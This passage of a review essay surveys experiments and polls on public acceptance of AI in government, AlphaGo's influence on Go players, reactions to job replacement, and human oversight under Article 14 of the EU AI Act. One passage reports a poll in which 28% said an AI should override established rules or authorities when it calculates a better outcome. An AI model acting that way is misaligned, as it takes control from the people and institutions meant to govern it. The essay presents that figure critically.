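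Three days later, workers who accepted the invitation learned which task they would do and who had chosen it for them. This "boss" was either a computer algorithm or a named member of the team, such as Danielle or Daniel. Some workers read that the boss had found them suitable for the better-paid task, and others that they were less suitable and would earn only $1. The researchers had assigned both the boss and the decision at random. Everyone then did the same work, reading eight expert comments and rating how positive or negative they were.

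The content of the comments also varied. Some workers read seven positive comments about AI and one negative, some read seven negative and one positive, and the rest read predictions about fashion. Four to seven days later, they received an invitation, seemingly from a different employer, to another survey that repeated the questions about government decisions.

The workers noticed who their boss was. One worker who didn't get the better-paid task wrote, "Algorithms have bugs sometimes. It's not my fault", and another complained that Daniel was clueless about them. Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort. They may also have made more mistakes, though that difference was borderline.

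Yet having an algorithmic boss did not detectably change workers' support for AI in public policy, whether or not the algorithm had given them the task they wanted. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardised scale that seems, from the margins of error, to run from about 0 to 1. The largest estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.015, so an effect much above 0.025 is unlikely.

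However, the experiment did not test the effect of seeing AI outperform a human, because the algorithm never did so. Each worker saw one decision about themselves, could not check whether it was right, and had only $2 at stake. Defendants or benefit claimants, who have far more to lose, might react more strongly.

Margalit and Raviv suggest that people may not connect their own experience with government policy, or may deliberately set that experience aside and consider the effects on society. People may also draw narrow lessons from their experience. Someone rejected by a hiring algorithm might oppose hiring algorithms in the civil service without changing their mind about police patrols, and the survey had no question about government hiring. The participants were also still new to AI, since only 15% were familiar with ChatGPT.

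### Reading about AI's strengths and weaknesses

Reading mostly positive comments about AI raised support for its use in government by about 0.043 to 0.045 on the same scale, compared with reading about fashion. This shift is small, but it is more than four times the largest estimated effect of having an algorithmic boss, and it was still present days later.

Negative comments lowered support, although positive ones seem to have had a stronger effect. Positive comments made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and negative comments made them 8 points less likely. The comments had some of their largest effects in this area, but little effect on views about parole and restraining orders, where support for AI was lowest to begin with.

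Sceptics became more supportive after reading positive comments, and people who had favoured AI became less supportive after reading negative ones. Negative comments had little effect on sceptics, perhaps because sceptics learned nothing new from them. Democrats and Republicans had similar views, and Margalit and Raviv suspect that people are open to persuasion partly because the parties have not yet taken sides. If they are right, people may become harder to persuade once the parties do.

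Workers also said which comment they found most persuasive. Among those who read positive comments, 26% mentioned AI's accuracy and 21% its potential to make workplaces safer. Only 7% mentioned that emotions or tiredness can make humans judge less consistently than AI, and 6% that AI is reliable while moods and other irrelevant factors influence humans. Praise for AI therefore seems to have persuaded more workers than criticism of people. This evidence is weak because it relies on workers' own accounts of what persuaded them.

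Like the flattering description of the forecasting model in 2015, the positive comments told people about AI's strengths without showing them any of its mistakes.

### Accuracy, cost and human involvement

Accuracy also mattered when people chose between specific systems. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of AI-assisted systems for processing permits and asked which they preferred. Everyone considered work visas, and each person also considered one of two parking permit schemes.

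The systems differed at random in several features at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. The algorithm was right 80%, 90% or 99% of the time. It made between 25% and 100% of the decision, with an administrator responsible for the rest. Processing an application cost £10 to £1,000 for visas and £10 to £100 for parking. The systems also differed in whether applicants could appeal and whether information about the algorithm was available.

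Accuracy and cost affected people's choices much more than human involvement. For visas, and for parking permits that depended on where people lived, respondents preferred the largest share of human involvement on offer, 75%. But when officials had wide discretion to award parking permits according to need and caring responsibilities, respondents preferred only 25%. This is surprising because judging someone's needs seems to call for a human more than checking an address does. People may have worried about how officials would use their discretion, though the experiment didn't test this.

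Horvath and colleagues also expected people to mind a system's faults less if a human had a larger role in it, but they found little evidence of this. The main exception was that people objected less to expensive parking permits when human involvement was high and officials had little discretion. Human involvement also hardly changed how fair people thought a system was, apart from a small increase for visas. People found systems more acceptable and fairer when they could appeal decisions.

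The importance of accuracy partly reflects the options people saw. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy cuts wrong decisions from 20 in 100 to 1 in 100. It is much harder to picture what changes when an algorithm makes 50% of a decision instead of 75%.

More importantly, every system used AI, and the descriptions did not include officials' accuracy without it. Someone who thinks officials get 95% of visa decisions right would see the 99% algorithm as an improvement and the 80% and 90% ones as worse than no algorithm, but had no way to express this. The results therefore show which AI systems people prefer, but give only indirect evidence of whether they would accept AI because it is better than officials.

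### Efficiency and the loss of control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) argues that AI's successes in government could eventually turn people against it. The paper draws on principal-agent theory, which is about what happens when one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whom they can't fully monitor.

Wuttke and colleagues describe a process they call "failure by success", in which a government gives routine work to AI because it is faster and cheaper, people like the results, and the government gives it more. Meanwhile, officials lose the skills to do the work themselves and can't easily tell how the AI reaches its decisions, and citizens may have no clear way to challenge those decisions. By the time people notice these problems, going back is difficult.

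They tested part of this argument on 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, about tax, welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. Some described humans doing the work, as they do now. Others described AI doing it and explained the advantages. The rest explained the same advantages but added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

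Reading about AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's sense that they were losing control from 4.14 to about 4.50. When people also read about any one of the three risks, that sense rose to around 5.4 and trust fell below the level among people who had read about human officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about both the benefits and a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

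Reading about AI's benefits did not make people want the state to use more of it. Of those who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read about AI's benefits. Wuttke and colleagues think the AI use described in the text largely satisfied people's demand for it. It may also have put some people off.

The wording of the questions probably exaggerated both the gain in trust and the loss of control. One of the two trust questions was whether "you can trust the government to make quick and good decisions", and people had just read that AI made the government more efficient. One of the two control questions was whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect one's life, which almost literally describes an AI. No one read about human officials becoming equally efficient, so the extra trust may have come from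 the better service rather than from AI.

The experiment also can't show that success leads to failure over time. Participants read a paragraph that presented the risks as real, but in practice people might never notice them, or the government might fix them. Still, the results suggest that even people who accept that AI does the work better may object to what they lose by letting AI do it.

### A day of deliberation

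In Norway, people who spent a day learning about and discussing AI in government became more supportive of it. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they study and discuss a subject. Participants read information about AI, talked in small groups and voted on which questions to put to a panel of experts. The researchers held two events in 2022 and compared the 118 participants with a control group of 89.

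The supplementary material, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports average support for three uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. The table shows these averages on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

| Use of AI | Participants, before → after | Control group, before → after |
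|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 |

After allowing for changes in the control group, deliberation raised support by 0.85 to 1.00 points. Participants went from mildly opposing AI decisions on parole to mildly supporting them, whereas the comments in Margalit and Raviv's experiment hardly changed views on the issue.

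A day of discussion is a much stronger treatment than eight short comments, and that alone may explain the difference. The questions also differed. The Norwegians said whether they supported "opening up the use of artificial intelligence" in parole decisions, which leaves room for a human to have the final say, while the Americans said whether they supported using an algorithm instead of a human. Bigman and Gray's participants, who strongly objected to a machine granting parole, had also read about a machine making the decision.

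The Norwegian results are harder to reconcile with the British ones, where learning about risks made people want less AI. One explanation is that Norwegian participants could ask experts about whatever worried them, while British participants read about a problem and got no answer. If so, the effect of knowledge on support depends on what people learn and whether anyone addresses their concerns. The Norwegian event combined reading, discussion and expert answers, so the results can't show which of these changed people's minds.

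The participants were also unusual. Only 207 people took part, out of a random sample of 24,001. About 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 37% of the whole sample. People willing to spend a day discussing algorithms may be more open to changing their minds about them.

### Who would otherwise decide

People can also become more supportive of AI without learning anything about it, if they learn something they dislike about the person it would replace. In summer 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, surveyed about 2,500 Americans on whether they would support AI setting the base interest rate, which the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, sets. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed the bank's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him.

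This let the researchers link the same person to either party without lying. People supported AI more when they read that a president from the other party, rather than their own, had appointed Powell. DiGiuseppe and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people in a polarised country may see AI as less partisan than a human.

They estimate that coming to see the chair as belonging to the other party raised support for AI by over 45%. That figure applies only to people whose view of Powell changed because of what they read, so the effect across the whole sample was smaller. Researchers calculate it by dividing the effect on everyone by the share of people whose view changed. For example, if the information raised support by 9 percentage points overall but changed the view of only one person in five, the estimate would be 9 / 0.2 = 45 points. The method assumes that the information affected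 support for AI only by changing people's view of Powell, but being reminded of Trump or Biden could have affected support in other ways.

Even if the true effect is well below 45%, the experiment is the best evidence here that support for AI depends on who would otherwise decide. Support for the AI changed when the researchers changed what people knew about the human. This is reasonable if people are comparing the two. Someone who thinks an AI would set interest rates fairly well may still prefer a chair they trust, but prefer the AI to a chair they suspect of favouring the other party.

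*Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Miller and Keiser on cameras that automatically catch drivers who run red lights. Black Americans supported the cameras significantly more than white Americans did, specifically when the researchers had prompted them to think about racial representation in the local police. An automatic camera leaves less to an officer's discretion, which matters more to people who expect officers to use that discretion against them.

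But people who have reason to distrust officials don't welcome every algorithm. In a Pew Research Center survey that Sidhu and colleagues cite, 45% of Black respondents thought it would be fair to use algorithms to create personal finance scores, compared with 25% of white respondents. But 61% of Black respondents thought it would be unfair to use scores that predict whether someone will commit a crime, compared with 49% of white respondents. People may suspect that an algorithm will repeat the bias of the officials it replaces, and sometimes they are right. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority declared illegal a planned system for sorting job-seekers after finding that it gave lower scores to women and people with disabilities.

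Distrust of humans may also lead people to rely on AI in matters outside government. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), 55 Colombian students imagined 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or needing to know when the light bulb was invented. For each, they chose a guide from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. They chose adults in 35% of cases and AI chatbots in 28%. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI, a pattern the researchers call "deferred trust".

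That result is only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and the students had to choose one of five guides. Those who ruled out the humans were left mostly with machines, so they may have chosen AI because they disliked it least rather than because they had come to trust it more. Much the same might be true of people who would rather have an AI than the other party's central banker.

By contrast, other evidence suggests that trust in government makes people more accepting of its AI. *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*, which examined a public welfare case in Norway, lists high trust in government among the main reasons for positive views of AI. Sidhu and colleagues found that people with populist attitudes were less supportive of using algorithms to make government fairer, even though they might be expected to welcome a way around officials.

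These findings are compatible if people distinguish between the official an AI would replace and the institution that would run it. A voter who distrusts one partisan central banker can see AI as an alternative, but someone who distrusts the whole government has no such reason to welcome AI, because the same government would choose the system and set its goals. In the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), more than four in ten people thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer were confident that governments would ensure safeguards such as fairness, privacy and human oversight.

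If distrust of whoever is in power increases support for AI, elections should change who supports it. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats with such trust fell from 72% to 41%. Support for AI making federal decisions might therefore have grown among Democrats and shrunk among Republicans, without any change in what AI can do. This is a prediction, and the AP-NORC figures measure trust in information rather than in decisions.

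### What polls ask

Polls on AI in government give very different results depending on what AI is compared with and how much authority it would have. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed 17,000 people in 16 countries and found that 55.6% supported more than half of the eight reasons offered for using algorithms in government. People on the right tended to favour reasons based on efficiency, such as making better use of public money, while those on the left tended to favour reasons based on fairness, such as avoiding officials' biases. But people can agree with a reason for using an algorithm without wanting it to make the decision.

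The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, regularly surveys about a thousand people from around 70 countries. Its *How the World Lives with AI* gives results for 2025, and its *People want to expand their democratic* gives some from the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports other results from these surveys. The table compares the results with those of two European surveys from 2019 that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

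| What people agreed with or chose | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "I prefer that algorithms judge me instead of humans" | 16% | European survey, 2019 |
| Letting an AI "make important decisions about the running of the country" | About 25% | Second European survey, 2019 |
| AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives | 37% | Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 |
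| The same | 36.6% | Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round |
| An AI would weigh their interests more fairly than a person | Almost 40% | CleanTechnica |
| Letting AI make the actual choice | 3.7% | CleanTechnica |

In the first European survey, 64% of respondents chose the alternative statement, which said that algorithms "might be objective" but expressed unease about computers making decisions about the respondent. These people preferred human judgment but did not have to deny that algorithms could be more objective. Each statement combined several claims, so it is unclear which claim people were responding to.

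Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* reports that 58% of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. This Collective Intelligence Project finding is often repeated as 58% of people trusting AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But people answered a separate question about each rather than choosing between them, so the share who trust chatbots but not officials could be anything from 30% (if everyone who trusts officials also trusts chatbots) to 58% (if no one trusts both).

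The project's summaries also overstate its results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says that the global public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions than their government representatives, although only about 37% agreed in 2025. The samples are also small for claims about the global public. The ninth round averaged 16 people per country, far too few to draw conclusions about most individual countries.

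Trusting a chatbot to act in one's interests is also different from wanting it to govern. People know chatbots as assistants that answer their questions and usually agree with them, whereas an official has to weigh their interests against other people's. In the 2025 results, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. A chatbot in government would depend on such a company or on the government itself. According to Project Liberty, Albania's government has already appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister.

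The gap between almost 40% and 3.7% in the table suggests that many people who think an AI would treat them more fairly still don't want it to decide. News coverage can obscure this difference. For example, CleanTechnica reports that almost half of respondents would like AI to help them with decisions about local services such as taxes and permits, then asks whether people would really rather have an AI set tax policy.

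People are more willing to give AI authority when asked about a case where it does better. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of participants thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. That is over seven times the share who would let AI make the actual choice, but the two questions came from different surveys, and respondents may have had different decisions in mind. The override question leaves out how anyone would know the AI had calculated correctly and who decided which outcome counts as better.

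## Whether AI's victories make people think humans are replaceable

Many people expect AI to match human professionals, but far fewer want it to replace them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 American adults before and after they read about AI. Before reading, 39% of people with an opinion in one group thought that AI would manage medical treatment at least as well as doctors in 10 to 20 years. Only 11% said they would then rather have an AI manage their own treatment, and 12% thought AI would put human experts out of a job.

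People can believe that AI can do a job without believing that it will take the job or that it should. A victory over a human is direct evidence only of what AI can do. There seems to be no experiment in which people saw an AI beat a human and then had all three beliefs measured, so the evidence comes from interviews, records of Go games and experiments in which people read about AI.

### What a victory shows

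A hospital manager who sees software find more tumours than radiologists do learns what the software can do, but can't conclude from this that the radiologists will or should lose their jobs. Whether they will also depends on the software's price, who is liable for its mistakes, and how much of their day radiologists spend reading scans. Whether they should depends on what patients want and how much the radiologists' livelihoods matter.

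*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which some employers saw expert assessments of how far machines could do the work of tax clerks, tax advisers or auditors. The researchers warn that these assessments measure technical feasibility and do not predict job losses.

People can also come to expect AI to take jobs by reading about layoffs, without seeing it do anything impressive. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), AI was the leading reason US employers gave for announced job cuts in each of the five months to July 2026, and accounted for 116,175 cuts that year. But total announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025, and announced hiring was 37% higher. Someone who followed only the news about AI layoffs could easily think jobs were disappearing faster than before.

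When only the result of a job matters, people can most easily go from believing that AI can do it to believing that AI should. If software finds more cracks in bridges than inspectors do, relying on the inspectors could lead to deaths. But a father's speech at his daughter's wedding loses most of its value if an AI gives it, no matter how good it is.

Medicine is somewhere in between. Among people who expected AI to be at least as good as human doctors, about seven in ten did not say they wanted an AI doctor, even assuming that everyone who did want one was in this group. However, the survey's wording was "as good as or better than" doctors, and someone who expects AI only to match doctors has no medical reason to switch. This share may therefore overstate how many people would refuse an AI they thought was clearly better.

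### The AlphaGo match

The best-known public victory of AI over a human came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Lee, a South Korean, was one of the best players in the world.

Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative, whereas one of the engineers described AlphaGo as "a very, very simple program".

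People in the forecasting experiments saw how far the model missed each time, whereas few viewers of the match could have judged AlphaGo's moves for themselves. They could see that it kept winning. Its strangest move might have looked like a mistake at first, but AlphaGo won that game. Viewers may have learned to doubt their own ability to recognize a mistake, which would make them less likely to lose confidence in an AI after seeing it do something odd.

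*Us vs. Them* (2017) reports interviews with 22 people about how they experienced AlphaGo's match and how their views of AI changed. They tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human, and they feared it might come back as a threat to human existence. The paper describes the relationship between people and AI as confrontational.

The match also affected how people thought about human abilities. *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) describes Go as an area where people had long considered humans supreme. Koreans came to speak of the "AlphaGo shock". Lee said the match "made me question human creativity".

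People can fear AI without thinking that humans are replaceable. Someone who dreads AI taking over may believe it will happen, but doesn't think it should. If the people in these interviews were typical, the match made AI seem more powerful without making viewers more willing to cede control to it.

But interviews with 22 people can't show how common these reactions were. They also can't show that the match caused the reactions, because the study didn't compare these people with similar people who had not followed the match. The study was about fear of technology, so its questions may have drawn out fears that people would not otherwise have mentioned.

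Many people already feared AI before AlphaGo won. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, describes a British Science Association survey in which 60% of the public feared that AI would take jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. The results came out in the same week as news of AlphaGo's victory, so most people had presumably answered before they knew who would win. Conn also mentions news reports that many South Koreans had become more afraid of AI. Researchers would have had to ask the same people about AI before and after the match to measure such a change.

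### How Go players used AI afterwards

Professional Go players responded to AlphaGo by learning from AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the superhuman program KataGo to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to play new sequences of moves earlier in the game.

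These players were not ceding control of their games, since they still chose every move themselves. They may have been taking the AI's advice during training, though, and could have simply memorised its moves. Shin and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways:

- Moves that differed from the AI's best choice also improved.
- Players improved in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the opening, although 99% of games had reached a sequence not seen before by move 21.
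- Players' replies improved even when their opponent had just departed from the AI's best choice, which would have taken the game away from any memorised sequence of best moves.

So memorising can't be the whole explanation, and players seem to have learned something more general from AI.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train daily by replicating AI's moves instead of developing their own style, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, makes the same choice as AI more than 37% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. In the data from 1950 to 2021, about 40% of all human moves matched the AI's best choice, although superhuman programs existed for only the last few years of that period. Good players will often agree with a strong program without copying it, though the two figures may cover different parts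 of the game.

At least one change in professional Go began before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly unresolved fights in different parts of the board depended on one another. This measure was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, when Go programs were improving but could not yet beat top professionals, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It then settled at a higher level than before the rise, close to that of AI programs.

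The players' improvement probably owed more to the programs released after the match than to watching AlphaGo win, though it is hard to say how much the match contributed. It gave players a reason to take AI seriously, but it lasted only five games, while the programs let them study as many positions as they liked. The spectators could judge AI only by the match.

Go also shows that AI can surpass people at a job without taking it. Professionals were still playing tournaments in 2026, ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee, because tournaments exist to see which human wins. In *8 years later* (2024), a post on Google's blog, Lee wrote that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match.

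Yet Lee did lose something he valued in the job. He retired three years after the match. He told MIT Technology Review that he learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted by towforce, 2026, in *Article*, on a computer chess forum). In 2026 he told a conference that he too had lost his job to AI, but that there was no need to panic (Yeon, 2026, in South Korea's *Financial News*). He also thinks AI has widened the skill gap between players, because the best ones make better use of it (*Seoul Shinmun*, 2026). If he is right, AI may make some professionals feel replaceable while strengthening the position of others in the same field.

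### Reading about AI's abilities

Experiments can show whether information about AI changes people's beliefs about replacement. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned people to read seven or eight pages about language models, recommendation systems (such as those that suggest films on Netflix) or the dangers of AI. To test whether human-like descriptions affect people's views, they showed half of the people in the first two groups phrases such as "how they think" and the other half plainer wording. The table shows the change in each belief in percentage points, apparently leaving out people who were unsure.

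| Belief | Language models (human-like / plain) | Recommendation systems (human-like / plain) | Dangers of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will match or surpass doctors | 0 / −5 | −6 / −2 | −4 |
| I would rather have an AI manage my treatment | +2 / +1 | −2 / +1 | −6 |
| AI will match or surpass teachers | +4 / −1 | −1 / −1 | +4 |
| I would want AI to be children's main teacher | +1 / +3 | 0 / +2 | −4 |
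| AI will replace human experts | +3 / +4 | +1 / −3 | +9 |

Human-like descriptions made little or no difference. On a combined measure of these five beliefs and one about whether AI can substitute for human company, the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of about nine.

The table also roughly shows how people respond to claims about AI's abilities. The text about language models included OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, which compared the model's results on difficult tests with those of PhD students. People who read it were no more likely than before to think that AI would match doctors. They became slightly more likely to think that AI would replace experts, while people who read about recommendation systems did not. However, the researchers did not test this difference between the groups, and it could be due to chance. The announcement dated from 2024, so it may have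 told people little they did not already know.

The text about dangers seems to have made people expect replacement more and want it less. The share who thought AI would replace experts rose by 9 percentage points, and the share who wanted an AI doctor fell by 6. The evidence for both changes was inconclusive, with only 97 people in this group. Very strong evidence showed that the text made people more negative about AI's effect on society, so their views could change in a single session. Their beliefs about replacement may be harder to change, or the text may have included too little about jobs.

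Reading about AI's progress can also change what people value in humans. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin studied this after noticing that people discussing AlphaGo's victories often turned to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their list of 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that AI shares, such as using logic and language, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed that respondents saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the distinctive attributes.

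In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential but did not rate the shared ones as less essential. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

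This is good evidence that news of AI's progress can make people emphasise what AI lacks. It suggests people can accept that AI is better than humans at something without concluding that humans matter less. But the experiments did not cover jobs, and the results could support different conclusions about them. Someone who comes to see relationships as the essence of being human may be more opposed to AI nurses but more relaxed about AI accountants.

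The reaction may also have changed since Santoro and Monin collected their data. They note in their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that they did so in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they ask whether people who routinely use such tools still feel threatened by AI's progress. Humour was on their list of distinctively human attributes, and many people have since seen a chatbot make a joke.

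When AI does seem to share humans' emotional abilities, people may think less of other humans. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes an experiment in which people who saw robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing, were more likely to support inhumane working conditions, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. *AI-induced dehumanization* explains that people attribute a humanlike mind to such machines but still see them as less human than people. They then come to see real workers as more like the machines.

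The effect reversed when the robots had extreme abilities unlike those of humans, and people then saw real people as more human. An AI that plays Go better than anyone may therefore do less to make humans seem replaceable than one that comforts people convincingly. This is a guess, because the experiments measured support for mistreating workers, not for replacing them.

### How little of the evidence is causal

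Most research on attitudes to AI can't show what changes those attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 12.4% (about 31) used survey experiments. It also found that people tend to be more sceptical of AI when they see it as replacing human judgment than when they see it as adding to what humans can do. This fits the low share who wanted an AI doctor, but it doesn't show how people would react to seeing an AI doctor outperform a human one.

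*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) examined how players of the video game StarCraft II respond when they learn that an AI is superhuman. It offers little evidence on whether people come to see humans as replaceable, because it measured trust and fairness instead. Experienced players reportedly took the disclosure as proof that they couldn't win and settled for lesser goals, such as delaying defeat. But many of the "players" were simulated personas, which can't show what real people would believe, and only 32 humans took part.

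People's views can also change when they work with AI themselves. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), 19 people reported more trust in AI after working with it on scientific ideas, and found that its work needed less human refinement than they had expected. The sample was tiny, and the questions were about how capable and useful AI was. Someone who finds AI more useful than expected may conclude either that it can replace them or that it makes them better at their job.

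### Losing a job to a machine or to a person

People's preferences about replacement also depend on whose job is at stake. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) compared how people feel about losing a job to a robot with how they feel about losing it to another person. The research included 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to TUM's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

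In an experiment described in Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. They were randomly assigned either to consider the choice as observers or to imagine that they were about to lose their own job. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of observers preferred the firm to hire other humans, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job.

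The researchers found that losing a job to a robot threatened people's self-worth less than losing it to another person, because people compare themselves less with machines. But it made them more worried about their economic future. The threat to self-worth was also smaller when people imagined losing their job to someone who relied on technology such as AI. TUM reports the same effects among people who had recently become unemployed.

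These experiments randomly varied the point of view, so they are good evidence that it affects people's preferences. But they don't show that people approve of replacement, because the worker lost the job in either case. They also didn't test whether a demonstration of the robot's ability would change people's reactions. A demonstration might make losing to a robot even less humiliating, since nobody else could have kept the job either. It might also deepen people's economic worries by suggesting that the robot could do their next job too.

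Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, thinks that employee representatives may respond less strongly to job losses from automation than to those from outsourcing. If so, AI could take over some jobs without much resistance from the workers who lose them, even if they never believe that it should. But most people only observe any particular job loss, and observers preferred human replacements, so customers and voters might object more than the workers do.

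## What the experiments imply for human oversight

Many laws allow organisations to use AI for serious decisions as long as a person oversees it. The experiments suggest that this person will often miss the AI's mistakes, and that if the AI is accurate enough, human review of every case can reduce the number of correct decisions. These findings are a good reason to change how people oversee AI but a much weaker reason to stop overseeing it, because average accuracy is a poor guide to rare, severe or deliberate failures.

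### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known oversight law. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

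- to understand what the system can and can't do, and to watch for anomalies
- to remain aware of automation bias
- to interpret the system's output correctly
- to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to override its output
- to stop the system safely

The provider, which develops the system, must make this possible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a separate article requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

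None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before the requirements begin. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

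*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that compliance requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that someone who rubber-stamps every decision provides no meaningful oversight, while someone who lets a system run but watches it and can step in may provide a lot.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming it. One difficulty is that both the provider and the deployer can contribute to the bias. For example, the provider designs the screen that reviewers use, and the deployer decides how much time they get for each case.

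Knowing about the bias also helps only to a limited extent. When Skitka taught students about errors of omission and commission, they followed fewer wrong instructions but still missed the events that the aid failed to announce. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That share doesn't show that the AI did harm overall, because if an aid prevents most other errors, most of those that remain will be ones it caused.

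### Whether people can do the job

Article 14 requires effective oversight but gives no measure of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that most oversight laws would fail such a test.

Green surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition. Green compared what such policies require of people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people can't reliably meet the requirements.

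Green's second objection is that these policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. A welfare agency that might have hesitated to buy an error-prone system can buy it and promise that caseworkers will check the results. If the caseworkers can't, claimants are no safer, and the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworkers for the errors.

A weak check can reassure the person who holds it. People were much more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts by just 2 percentiles. Whether such a check also reassures the public is less clear, since British respondents thought AI permit systems were about as fair with human involvement as without it.

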